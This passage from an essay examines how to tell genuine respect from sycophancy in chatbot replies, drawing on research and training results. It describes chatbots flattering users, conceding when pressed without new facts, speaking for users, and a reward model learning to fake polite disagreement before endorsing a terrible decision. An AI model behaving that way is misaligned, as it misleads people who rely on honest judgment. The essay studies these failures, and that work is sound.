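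A chatbot can easily appear to take a person's reasons into account by repeating them before giving the answer it would have given anyway. To test for this, researchers could keep the events the same, change the reason the person gives, and check whether more than the opening sentence of the reply changes. They should also include reasons that ought to make no difference, because a chatbot that changes its answer for every reason isn't weighing them. For example, a writer's long explanation of how hard they worked is a reason for sympathy, but not for a higher opinion of the story. In Anthropic's study of personal guidance, some users pushed back by supplying a lot of one-sided detail.

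Disagreeing with a person without replacing their account of themselves is harder to define. An AI might tell a woman who thinks she is a bad mother, "I don't think one bad evening makes you a bad mother, though I can see why it's bothering you." Or it might say, "You don't really think you're a bad mother. You're looking for reassurance." Both replies disagree with her judgment, but the second also tells her what she is thinking. It may be right, since models do often describe users as seeking validation, but she is still the one with the authority to say so. GPT-4o made a similar mistake when it cheerfully rewrote people's bad experiences in the first person, because it was speaking for them.

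Chatbots need to take the same care with people's values. Anthropic lists distorting people's value judgements as a separate danger from distorting their beliefs about reality. For example, if a woman thinks being home in the evenings matters more than a promotion, a chatbot that tells her she is being too hard on herself may be replacing her priorities while appearing to comfort her.

The difference between confirmation and respect is clearest in how a chatbot responds when the user objects. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) cites evidence that models often start with a counter-argument and then concede when a user presses them. Conceding is right if the user has supplied a new fact or is correcting the chatbot about their own feelings. If they have only repeated themselves, a respectful reply would acknowledge what they know but leave the disagreement standing, for example by saying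 "I see it differently, but you know your family and I don't."

This restraint has limits. If someone believes their neighbours are beaming thoughts into their head, a chatbot can accept that they are frightened, which they know better than anyone, but it should say plainly that it doesn't believe the explanation and that they should talk to a doctor.

### Objections to the marks

A single reply may not show whether a chatbot is being respectful, deferential or harsh. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman who left her son alone overnight, "Yes, that was a serious failure." It might be judging what happened, or it might agree with all self-criticism or be hard on everybody. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* has the same difficulty with arithmetic, where repeating a user's answer may be sycophantic or simply correct. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025)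 also argue that researchers struggle to separate sycophantic replies from related behaviour and have neglected how people perceive those replies. The marks therefore describe patterns across conversations, and anyone who applies them to a screenshot of just one is likely to misjudge it.

Training could also teach a chatbot to imitate the marks of respect. If raters like replies that mention their reasons and disagree politely about something minor, a reward model can learn to score such replies highly, and the chatbot may raise a trivial objection before endorsing a terrible decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on respect describes a human version of this, a teenager who despises adults but is polite to a friend's parents because he wants to borrow the car. According to the entry, behaviour expresses respect only if it comes from acknowledging that the other person is owed it.

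The teenager will probably stop acting respectful once he has the car keys. A chatbot trained for approval should likewise stop seeming respectful when respect won't win approval, such as when an honest answer is sure to annoy the user, or when the conversation is unlike anything in its training. Some evidence suggests that better behaviour can carry over to new situations. Anthropic built training examples from the kinds of relationship conversation in which Claude had tended to be sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was then sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship advice, and it also improved on other topics. The improvement on other topics suggests that the training taught more than a few set phrases about relationships. But Anthropic measured sycophancy, not respect, and a model could become less agreeable in general without paying more attention to people's reasons.

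Some people would say this is beside the point because a machine can't respect anyone. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) argues that language models can't literally be sycophants because they have no interests, no idea of advantage and no social goals, and proposes calling them complacent instead. If so, it is hard to see how they could literally be respectful either. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on respect says that whoever gives respect is typically a conscious, rational person who is accountable for failing to give it.

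According to the same entry, however, things that are not persons can express respect. A law against torture expresses respect for people, although the law has no feelings about them. A chatbot's replies might express respect or disrespect in the same way. The comparison is imperfect because legislators choose the words of a law, while nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic chooses the words of a particular reply. But the companies choose what to reward in training, and a company that knowingly trains a chatbot to tell people whatever keeps them coming back disrespects those people, whatever is going on inside the model.

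### What shows across many cases

With enough conversations, researchers can use the regression test described earlier to find out whether a chatbot's verdicts follow the evidence or the user's self-view. They can also check whether it responds to relevant reasons and ignores irrelevant ones, and whether it defers more readily about feelings than about abilities. The last check may be the most telling, because a chatbot that always defers or always argues will treat "I'm a genius" and "I'm grieving" alike, while one that gives proper weight to people's authority about themselves should accept the second more readily.

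A quality that is a reason to respect one person is a reason to respect anyone else who has it. A chatbot that takes a wife's account of her own hurt seriously should do the same for her husband when he describes the same quarrel. But if it accepts whichever account it is given, including what each spouse says about the other's motives, it is deferring to whichever spouse is using it.

Behaviour can't show why a chatbot acts as it does. One chatbot might give good answers because something in it registers what people are owed, and another because its developers rewarded such answers. If both gave the same replies in every conversation, even when honesty displeased the user, nobody could tell them apart from transcripts. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether to submit a story. It matters more to someone who talks to an AI companion every night because they want somebody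 to respect them, since even a perfect record of fair and attentive replies would leave open whether anybody was there to respect them.
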